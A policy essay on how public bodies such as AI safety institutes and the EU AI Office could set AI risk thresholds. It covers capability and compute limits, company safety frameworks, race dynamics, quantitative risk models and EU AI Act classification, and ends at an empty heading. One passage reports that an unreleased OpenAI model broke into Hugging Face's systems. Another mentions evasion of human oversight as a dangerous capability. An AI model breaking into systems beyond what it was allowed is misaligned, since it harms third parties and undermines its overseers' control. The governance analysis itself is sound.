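# Setting AI Risk Thresholds from Outside: AI Safety Institutes, the EU AI Office and the Legal Powers They Need

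## What AI risk thresholds are and why companies struggle to keep their own

An AI risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how dangerous an AI model may become before its developer has to add safeguards or withhold the model. The companies that build the most capable models write most of these limits themselves, in policies known as safety frameworks, and also decide whether a model has crossed one. Competition makes it hard for them to keep to these limits. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdrew its commitment to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, citing competition as a reason. Public bodies could set and enforce the thresholds instead. The main candidates are the national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises them under a statute.

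### Risk, capability and compute

The word "threshold" covers several different measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone is willing to accept. The standard example comes from aviation, where regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have good data on how aircraft fail. No such data exists for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, adds in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that AI systems may fail in ways nobody has seen before. The Forum regards risk thresholds as the most direct kind of limit, but for these reasons considers them very difficult to apply for now.

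A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A developer can test for that ability without estimating how many people would ask for the instructions or manage to use them.

A compute threshold is a cruder limit, set as the amount of training computation above which rules apply. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its most demanding class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

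Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Each proxy is easier to measure than what it replaces but tracks it imperfectly. Better algorithms can produce dangerous abilities with less compute, and a very large model may be harmless, so the Forum recommends compute only as a first filter. Capability thresholds don't account for the circumstances in which a model is used. For example, knowledge of pathogens is less dangerous in a model that only vetted biologists can access. Company frameworks still use capability thresholds more than any other kind, as a compromise between relevance to risk and ease of measurement.

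A company can still go ahead with a model that crosses a capability threshold, if it meets certain conditions. The company usually tests its models at intervals, often with an earlier alert level so that no model crosses the threshold unnoticed between tests. When a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy it, and others keep users from misusing it. The company then goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

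OpenAI dealt with much of this publicly in 2026. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had already reached that level, and it paused the work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first it had placed at that level, and that release would require stronger safeguards. The company said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra before release, but OpenAI itself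 had defined the threshold and decided whether Astra met it.

### The safety institutes and the AI Office

Britain launched the first AI safety institute around the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. The institute's job is measurement. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then its director and chief technology officer, reports that it tested 16 models in twelve months. Automated question sets quickly measured a model's abilities, and specialists in a particular threat then probed it in depth. In some trials, novices attempted a potentially harmful task with AI to measure how much it helped them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all worked with the institute on tests. Ilott and Leung stress that the results are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. By late 2024 there were ten comparable bodies in an international network.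 The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most institutes give governments evidence but cannot make a company hand over a model or keep one off the market, so a government that wants to act on the evidence must rely on other powers.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in early 2024. The Office carries out the part of the EU AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The Act places duties on every "provider", meaning a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Heavier duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". Providers are legally obliged to answer the Office,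 and the Commission can fine those that break the rules. However, under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, providers still write their own limits, in the form of "systemic risk tiers".

### How companies came to write their own limits

The British government helped shape the present arrangement. Before the 2023 summit, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and issued a companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), listing what such policies might contain. The first item was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer would set thresholds beforehand, attach specific safeguards to each, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The paper called these "risk thresholds" but linked them to dangerous capabilities and test results, which makes them closer to capability thresholds in the sense above.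 They were to be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Developers would also set lower buffer thresholds to avoid overshooting, and tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold.

None of this was compulsory. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies" and that the companies were best placed to judge what applied to them. Some of the practices already existed. Anthropic, for example, had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a month earlier.

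At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. Each agreed to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation. If no mitigation could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The governments present were less specific. According to Ilott and Leung, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain capabilities without appropriate mitigations, and named help with chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The partners left the specific thresholds for later work with industry and researchers.

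The pledge did lead developers to publish safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with published frameworks, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It puts capability thresholds first among the elements these frameworks share.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both apply their thresholds internally. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At Google DeepMind, an internal "governance function" makes that decision. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

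Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In that time it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once and its threshold for automated AI research twice, explaining that the latter had "proven difficult to operationalize". It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is revising a threshold because it has learned something or because the threshold is inconvenient. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on that year's rewrite, credits Anthropic with building stronger safeguards but adds that its requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

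### What the frameworks provide for a careless competitor

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each written something relevant to how they would respond if a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards. None of them promises to keep to its own thresholds in that case.

In 2023, as PC Gamer recalls, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But it said Anthropic might lower its requirements if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the risk.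 The February 2026 rewrite, which Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the policy's most significant update yet, split the policy into a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

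The remaining commitments are conditional promises about "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. Neither promise requires Anthropic to delay if a close rival has poor safeguards, although it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the promises do not cover.

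Anthropic instead commits to explaining its decision when industry-wide risk is high and it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. It must report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how far that comparison shaped the decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument played a major part in the decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance.

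Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers the safeguards on other publicly available models when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company may also lower the security it recommends for a model's weights if comparable public models have weaker security. For models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up, Google DeepMind does not list rivals' safeguards among the factors for judging deployment, though it may still compare its security with that of others.

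OpenAI's clause is the bluntest and has the most conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at once. OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra in September 2026. By then it had announced a rewrite, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

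The marginal risk argument is reasonable for a single decision. If anyone can already get a dangerous ability from one poorly guarded model, a second source adds less danger than the first did. The argument works badly over a series of decisions. Once company B has relaxed its safeguards because company A did, B's model becomes part of the baseline for company C, and A can then point to both B and C. Each step adds little risk, but the total keeps growing. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective would slow this increase without stopping it. Anthropic's rule that it must say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms would at least make the increase visible. In every case, the company itself judges how careless its rivals have been.

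### The incentive to release, as a game

A simple game shows why companies can struggle to keep their own thresholds even if nobody involved has bad character. Two companies each have a model that has crossed its risk threshold. Each must choose whether to release its model or hold it back, and neither can bind the other to a choice. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for each company.

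| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A releases** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 5 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not solve it, because A still does better by releasing even if B promises to hold and A believes the promise.

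The 0 can reflect losses other than profit. Anthropic worries that if it fell behind, it would lose the means to do safety research, and even a company that cared only about that research could put a low number on being the only one to stop.

The result depends on the numbers, though. Suppose mutual release were so dangerous that it was worth −1 to each company. A company that expected its rival to release would do better to hold, since 0 beats −1, so releasing would no longer be the best choice in every case. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, which implies payoffs of roughly this kind for the most extreme risks. Such payoffs are less plausible for lesser risks. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, most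 of the harm falls on people outside the company, so the company's own payoffs leave much of it out.

### Repeated dealings, liability and reputation

The standard reply is that companies do not play once. They meet again with every generation of models, and a company that breaks ranks today can expect its rivals to do the same tomorrow. Suppose each company holds until the other releases, after which both release for good, and suppose each values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one. Holding for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Releasing now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding is at least as good when

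3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. A company that gives the next round at least half as much weight as this one therefore has a selfish reason for restraint.

That figure is not demanding, but it assumes that each company sees at once what the other has done. If a breach goes unnoticed for one extra round, the company that cheats collects 5 twice, the condition becomes *d*² ≥ 1/2, and *d* has to be at least about 0.71. Companies can easily see a rival's public release, but it is much harder for them to see the quality of the safeguards around it or what the rival does with a model internally. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". To help, it published its own progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts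 text, even though the figures were commercially sensitive.

The calculation also assumes another round on similar terms. A company that expects the next generation of models to automate AI research, and perhaps decide the race, has little reason to value later rounds, so the prospect of those rounds does least to restrain it when the stakes are highest.

Liability and reputation work differently, by lowering the reward for releasing alone. With these numbers, they would have to reduce the company's payoff by more than the 2 points it gains by doing so. Liability seems poorly suited to catastrophe, because a court acts after the harm and no company can pay damages larger than everything it owns. Reputation seems more promising. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, and says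 that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. In his account, Anthropic's framework led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and California and New York then adopted the idea in state law.

Companies can copy a framework more easily than they can keep a promise in it that hurts their business. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to a statement to Business Insider relayed by Firstpost. Anthropic had gained the most from making the promise, but the benefit to its reputation was not enough to make the promise worth keeping.

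Evidence from the second half of 2026 suggests that companies can sometimes restrain themselves. In August OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". It took these measures after another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI said the breach was not its only reason for tightening its practices.

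Anthropic followed on 30 November, announcing that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts on human intentions. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay can use up a large part of a lead.

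The simple game predicts none of this, and the loss from pausing may even have been smaller than the game's numbers imply, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That rise needs careful interpretation, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and Anthropic's products had kept shipping on schedule, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical personal newsletter Tech Trenches, points out. Its stronger objection is that outsiders cannot verify the pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. A rival that wanted to reward the pause by holding back too would have to rely on little more than Anthropic's word.

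So there is decent evidence that a leading developer will accept delays of weeks, at a time of its own choosing. That evidence doesn't show whether one would keep holding back a model while a competitor sold a comparable one without safeguards, and the frameworks allow developers to go ahead in that case. Both companies have asked for outside rules. OpenAI wants shared standards so that caution does not put a developer at a disadvantage. Amodei wants legislation "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic's policy proposes that third parties determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate.

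## Choosing an acceptable level of risk and turning it into a capability limit

A public body that took over setting thresholds from the companies would have to decide how much harm from AI society will tolerate, then work out the level of capability at which a model would exceed that amount. Companies have mostly set capability limits without first deciding how much harm is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found no developer that had explicitly stated the probability and severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no acceptable probability for such harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it at 16% for setting a risk tolerance, noting that its capability thresholds have no explicit link to that definition.

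### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how to turn an acceptable level of risk into a capability limit. A regulator or company first sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of some harm. It then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI system's abilities to that harm, for example from laboratory instructions to a released pathogen to deaths. It uses this model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards attached to it should bring the risk back down. Nobody can map every route for a general-purpose technology, so the paper suggests starting with a few important scenarios.

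In their view, companies setting capability thresholds have mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm is. This can make a threshold too strict, for example where society has improved its defences.

The regulator must also say which harms the limit covers, over what period, and whether it applies to total risk or only to the risk that AI adds. A twelve-month period fits the business year but leaves out weapons that take several years to develop. Measuring added risk requires a baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes competitors' expected models, each company could become reckless because it expects the others to be. The frameworks' clauses about careless rivals have the same weakness. A regulator could avoid it by setting one baseline for every company, such as the risk without any advanced AI.

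### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a government will tolerate an added probability of 1 in 10,000 a year that AI leads to a mass-casualty attack. It believes there are five attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI.

A new model multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *u*. Safeguards stop a share *s* of misuse, and the attackers they stop keep their original chance. The yearly probability that the model adds is then roughly

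5 × 1/100,000 × (*u* − 1) × (1 − *s*).

The formula uses *u* − 1 because only the increase counts. For the result to stay within 1 in 10,000,

(*u* − 1)(1 − *s*) ≤ 2.

Without safeguards, *u* can be at most 3. If safeguards stop 90% of misuse, *u* can be as high as 21. These values give the government a capability limit. A developer must add safeguards to any model that more than triples an attacker's chance of success, and those safeguards must stop over 90% of misuse if the model multiplies that chance by more than 21.

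The number of attempts is the least reliable estimate because most attempts would fail unnoticed, so the government could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Attempts a year | Highest *u* without safeguards | Highest *u* if safeguards stop 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 201 |
| 5 | 3 | 21 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 3 |

A model that improves an attacker's chances by a quarter is over the limit if there are 50 attempts a year, but if there is only one attempt every two years, a model could improve those chances twentyfold and need no safeguards. A tenfold error in the original chance of success would move the limit as far as a tenfold error in the number of attempts, because the formula multiplies the two numbers.

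A model might also encourage more people to try. If it doubled the number of attempts, the highest permissible *u* without safeguards would fall from 3 to 1.5.

### Reasons for and against using risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds mainly because they deal directly with harm to society. They also see practical advantages. A regulator can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow much more risk in one field than in the other. A company that has committed to a numerical limit will find it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that a higher risk is acceptable. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards than a regulator would have prescribed.

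Their main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on modelling and expert opinion, which work badly for rare disasters. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on attackers and society's weak points. In the example, a company could estimate *u*, but only a government could say much about the number of attempts.

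A strict limit also rewards whoever produces a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or have separate outside assessors each estimate one stage of an attack.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them. A developer might keep a capability threshold that the risk estimate suggests is too lax, because the capability brings large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. Exceeding a risk threshold could oblige the company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. Decisions could depend more on the estimates as they improve. This is sensible advice for a regulator, but a company that only has to consider an estimate can set it aside when it is inconvenient, so the advice works better if somebody else has the final say.

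### Later attempts at the calculation

Since 2024, researchers have tried to do the calculation with real evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which deals mainly with cybercrime, breaks each attack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage from a success. Experts estimate these for a world without AI, then estimate how they would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. A simulation combines the experts' ranges into a result that a regulator could compare with its limit, for instance that a model above a certain score would probably lead to expected damage of more than $1 billion a year.

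The method is slow, since one risk model can take scarce specialists up to a month of part-time work. It probably underestimates total damage where a few very large losses make up most of it. It also leaves out the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack once success becomes easier.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did include that effect. He studied one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. AI would reach his capability threshold if, in a randomised trial, it enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise an influenza virus, and if it also helped produce attack plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. He then estimated how many people have the means, how many of those could succeed without being caught, how many would try,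 how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

Without further safeguards, crossing the threshold raised the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the higher death figure is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work, and their median probabilities were 0.1% and 0.6%. These are close to his estimates, but the reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, and some of their individual ranges did not overlap.

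In Righetti's risk model, the number of people able to make a virus rose about tenfold, but the risk rose only sevenfold because other obstacles remained. Raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% alone kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year. If one in a million graduates also attempted an attack, expected deaths passed 100,000 a year. The capability limit therefore depends heavily on how many people want to carry out such an attack, which no test of an AI model can measure.

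Righetti's threshold would come far too late by the standard of the worked example. An increase of about 0.9 percentage points is some 90 times the tolerated 1 in 10,000. In rough proportion, a government with that tolerance would have to act when AI enabled an extra 0.1% of graduates to make the virus, rather than an extra 10%. A trial would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect such a small change from his baseline of 1%, so the government would have to rely on indirect signs of danger or accept more risk.

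The methods have improved faster than the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no fully validated way to assess how likely or severe AI harms are. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still thought it hard to set credible baselines in biology, partly because so much laboratory skill is tacit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out what would be needed to quantify cyber thresholds, while California's SB 53 already requires developers to specify thresholds for catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists both choosing risk criteria and deciding whether to accept a risk among the field's unsolved problems.

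### What nuclear and aviation regulators do

Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Murray and colleagues convert this to one such failure in 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft.

British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Many industries apply a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to risks between two such limits. The operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

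The Dutch nuclear regulator is stricter about larger accidents. It allows a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. An accident that kills 100 times as many people must therefore be 10,000 times less likely.

These figures came from several kinds of reasoning. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, looked at the everyday dangers people already accept. He proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor, and consulted the public. Shipping regulators calculated aviation's economic benefit per death and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation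 for its good statistics and excellent safety record.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their acceptable level of risk from another industry or country. In their paper, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Regulators with much better data than anyone has for AI still set limits that differ by a factor of 100,000. Better evidence would help an AI regulator estimate the risk, but the regulator would still have to choose a limit.

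The aviation comparison is weak for estimating risk, partly because AI lacks aviation's failure data. AI developers also release a different model every few months, and attackers adapt when a safeguard blocks them. An aviation regulator can count flight hours, and the American nuclear limits apply to people living within 1 mile or 50 miles of a plant, but a model's users and victims may be anywhere. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for high-risk AI, says that some uses have no accident record and no social agreement on an acceptable failure rate. It finds that no major jurisdiction has yet set such rates for AI.

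Nuclear power is a closer precedent. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris where some participants objected that AI was too new and changeable for precise limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Nuclear analysts also rely on expert estimates where records are sparse. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals mainly to decide what to require of plants, much as Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds.

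Engineers design a reactor from known physical principles and can trace how its parts might fail, but nobody can do that for a large AI model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that AI will need research into provably safe models before it can offer the guarantees that are routine in industries like nuclear power. An AI regulator could therefore reasonably adopt the nuclear procedure, and perhaps even a tolerated number of deaths, but it could not be as confident in the risk estimates.

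### Who should choose, and what has been agreed

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to define risk thresholds. A regulator has more authority than a company to decide on behalf of the people who might be harmed, and it has better incentives because it doesn't profit from a model's release. Companies should set risk thresholds only if regulators do not.

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, reach a similar conclusion from a much more critical position. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of also deciding how much risk to accept, and of using talk of an arms race and speculative "existential" risks to justify lower standards. They point out that Starr did his own work during a real nuclear arms race. They want AI in military and safety-critical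 systems to meet the limits that already apply there. That is a good answer for an AI model installed in a weapon or a power station, but it doesn't help much with a chatbot that might assist a poisoner, because no existing limit covers such a chatbot.

Governments have agreed on very little about how much AI risk is acceptable. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, they declared only an intention to "identify thresholds at which the level of risk" from a frontier model would be severe without appropriate mitigations. The passage gives neither a probability nor a number of deaths. At the Paris workshop, people from AI companies, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries accepted that any threshold contains value judgements and called for continuous public involvement. They did not settle how to measure risk or what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

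The best evidence of expert opinion comes from Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a project of researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 experts, mostly from the OECD's own network, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average ratings on who should set thresholds were:

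| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and others | 1.08 |

The experts clearly rejected the present arrangement, but they did not want governments to decide alone. A regulator that consults widely, as the American nuclear regulator did, is compatible with both views. A panel could recommend a threshold, but some public body would need the legal power to impose it. The experts strongly agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46).

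They also agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model (1.22) and, more weakly, help set capability thresholds (0.56). Private-sector respondents were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk (−0.08), while the rest were mildly in favour (0.70). The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block release. Almost everyone worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

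Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive, with good reason. They never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea. They also took several definitions from the 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues, which Schuett co-wrote, so the questions were framed partly in its terms. The experts rejected company control too strongly for this framing to explain the result, but the finding of mild support for deriving capability limits from risk is less reliable.

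### The objection that nobody can estimate these risks

In a public consultation alongside the survey, some participants complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability" of harm. The Frontier Model Forum prefers capability thresholds for much the same reason. If estimates of deaths can range from 1,200 to 305,000, it may seem more honest to base the threshold on a dangerous capability and leave out probabilities.

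Whoever sets a capability limit also decides how much risk is acceptable, but without writing it down. Suppose an official decides that a model may triple an attacker's chance of success and gives no figures. If there are 5 attempts a year, each with the chance of success assumed earlier, the official has accepted an added risk of 1 in 10,000. If there are 50, the official has accepted 1 in 1,000. The limit permits some risk either way, and the public cannot tell how much. Koessler and colleagues make the same point about companies, which implicitly decide what risk is acceptable each time they develop or release a model.

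This reply is right, but it doesn't make the estimates any better. Participants at the Paris workshop warned that a precise-looking number can conceal the value judgements behind it. A company can also find support for almost any limit in a very wide range. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities where experts disagree, which at least makes the uncertainty visible. Experts can describe the options, but a government then has to make a political choice about how cautious to be. If it thinks the number of attempts lies between 0.5 and 50 a year, it could plan for 50 and impose safeguards on many models that would have done little harm. It could instead plan for 5 and accept that the true risk may be ten times what it meant to allow.

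Another advantage of written estimates is that events can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model predicted to increase cyber damage tenfold. If losses then stay flat, the estimate needs revising, whereas a forecast of "significant" damage could fit almost any outcome. This check works for cybercrime because attacks happen all the time, but it would do little for mass-casualty attacks. A decade without one is about 99% likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and about 99.9% likely if it is 1 in 10,000, so a government could wait ten years and still not know which figure was right.

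## Deciding which models are covered: computation, benchmark scores and number of users

Regulators cannot carry out a full risk analysis of every AI model, so they need a rule for picking out the models worth examining. The EU AI Act uses its "systemic risk" class for this purpose. A provider can still sell a model in this class, but must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. Including a harmless model gives its provider some unnecessary work, but if a dangerous model is left out, nobody has a duty to look for the danger. This is a good reason to set the threshold well below the level at which a regulator would want to stop a release.

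### How the AI Act classifies models

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model enters the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also add a model by decision if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

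The definition is relative, so its meaning changes whenever a better model appears. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is easier to apply. The Act presumes that any model above it has high-impact capabilities.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack sufficient support. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model when it learns that the model meets the condition. If the Commission has designated a model under the Act's wider criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons. The Commission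 must also keep a public, up-to-date list of the models in the class.

The Act does not say when a provider "knows" that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a provider knows once it commits its chips to the main training run, usually days or weeks before the run starts. Training then takes two to six months, so the AI Office would hear about a model long before the public could use it. This early notice makes the provider's right to object awkward to use, because the provider would have to show that a model it has not yet trained is harmless. The study suggests that the provider could point to similar existing models and should send the Office more detail once training ends.

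Annex XIII lists seven criteria for designation by decision. The first four are the model's number of parameters, its training data, its training compute, and the kinds of input and output it handles. The fifth covers benchmarks and other evaluations, including those of the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two are the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The Annex presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. It assigns no weights to the criteria, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

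### A threshold from 2023

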